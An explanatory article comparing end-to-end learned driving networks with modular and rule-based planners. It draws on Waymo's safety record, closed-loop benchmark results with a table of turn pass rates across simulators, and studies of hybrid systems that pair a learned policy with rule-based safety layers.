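Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that the companies describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Their case rests partly on the weaknesses of the traditional modular stack, and Hu, whose employer Motional is also moving towards fully end-to-end driving, lists several. Each module passes on only what engineers chose to include, so useful context is lost. Small errors in perception grow as they pass through prediction and planning. Rules also conflict in unexpected ways as they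 multiply, which makes the system harder to extend to new places.

Autoware's developers add that with a single network, nobody has to decide in advance what it should detect. They also accept much of Waymo's criticism. A single network is hard to debug and validate, and one that only imitates people may copy drivers who don't stop at stop signs. The final stage of their plan combines a learned driving model with a separate "safety guardian", which is fairly close to Waymo's arrangement.

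Waymo's best evidence for its approach is its driving record. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and in December 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This shows that a system with structured outputs and a validator can work, but not that a pure end-to-end system would do worse with the same sensors, maps and data, because the comparison is with human drivers. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants others to meet also favour the company with the longest record.

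The readable outputs matter more than the validator for understanding the car's goal. An engineer who finds "lorry, exit lane, 12 metres per second" among the outputs can at least ask whether the car drove past its exit because of the lorry. If a network only produces steering commands, the engineer has to infer the reason from how the car behaves at many similar junctions.

### How the planners compare in closed loop

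Rule-based planners still do surprisingly well in some tests. NavSafe-∞, a benchmark from September 2026, recreates 28 kinds of safety-critical events in photorealistic simulation. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for a rule-based planner.

Comparisons like this can make rule-based planners look better than they are. On NAVSIM, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 89.1 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, ahead of TransFuser at 83.4, but it received the true positions of everything around it, while TransFuser had to work from cameras and lidar. NaviHydra outscored PDM-Closed with 92.7, using only cameras and lidar.

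High NAVSIM scores don't carry over reliably to closed-loop driving. On turns in NAVSIM, the four policies that Gao and colleagues could compare directly produced successful plans 86 to 95 per cent of the time. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same policies passed between 9 and 68 per cent of turns, depending on the simulator. The table gives the pass rates for all the policies in *LaWanle*, along with the navigation input that each one's developers trained it to use:

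| Policy | Navigation input | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Command | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | Command as text | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | Command | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | Command | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Route as text | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | Target points | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | Route and command | 76% | 56% | 47% |
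| Recorded human drive | – | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The three policies with a route or target points did much better in AlpaSim, but they were also the only ones whose developers had trained or tested them there, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of navigation inputs. In HUGSIM, the best result came from a policy that received only a command. Most failures had little to do with other traffic, since collisions with vehicles accounted for about a tenth of them.

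Easy routes can also make a policy look better than it is. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner without cameras scored 32.2 per cent on a set of HUGSIM scenarios, close to the 36.4 per cent of its camera-based counterpart. The scenarios came from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

Hybrid systems combine learned planning with rules. Hu and colleagues' review reports that in cars on real roads, learned methods mostly handle the higher-level choices, with conventional methods below them as a safety layer. Gao and colleagues tested one such layer, a set of rules that adjusted the speed of a learned policy's plans. The policy began as the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Without the rules, its overall AlpaSim score fell from 0.91 to 0.79, but the share of turns it passed fell only from 75 to 71 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

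The model learned to turn through training, without a hand-written rule or cost term for going round a corner. The original model passed 19 per cent of the AlpaSim turns, and training on recorded human driving raised this to 51 per cent. The researchers then let the policy drive in simulation and, for each position it reached, showed it a path back to the line the human had taken. Together with the speed rules, this raised the figure to 76 per cent. The researchers changed only 5 per cent of the model's parameters.
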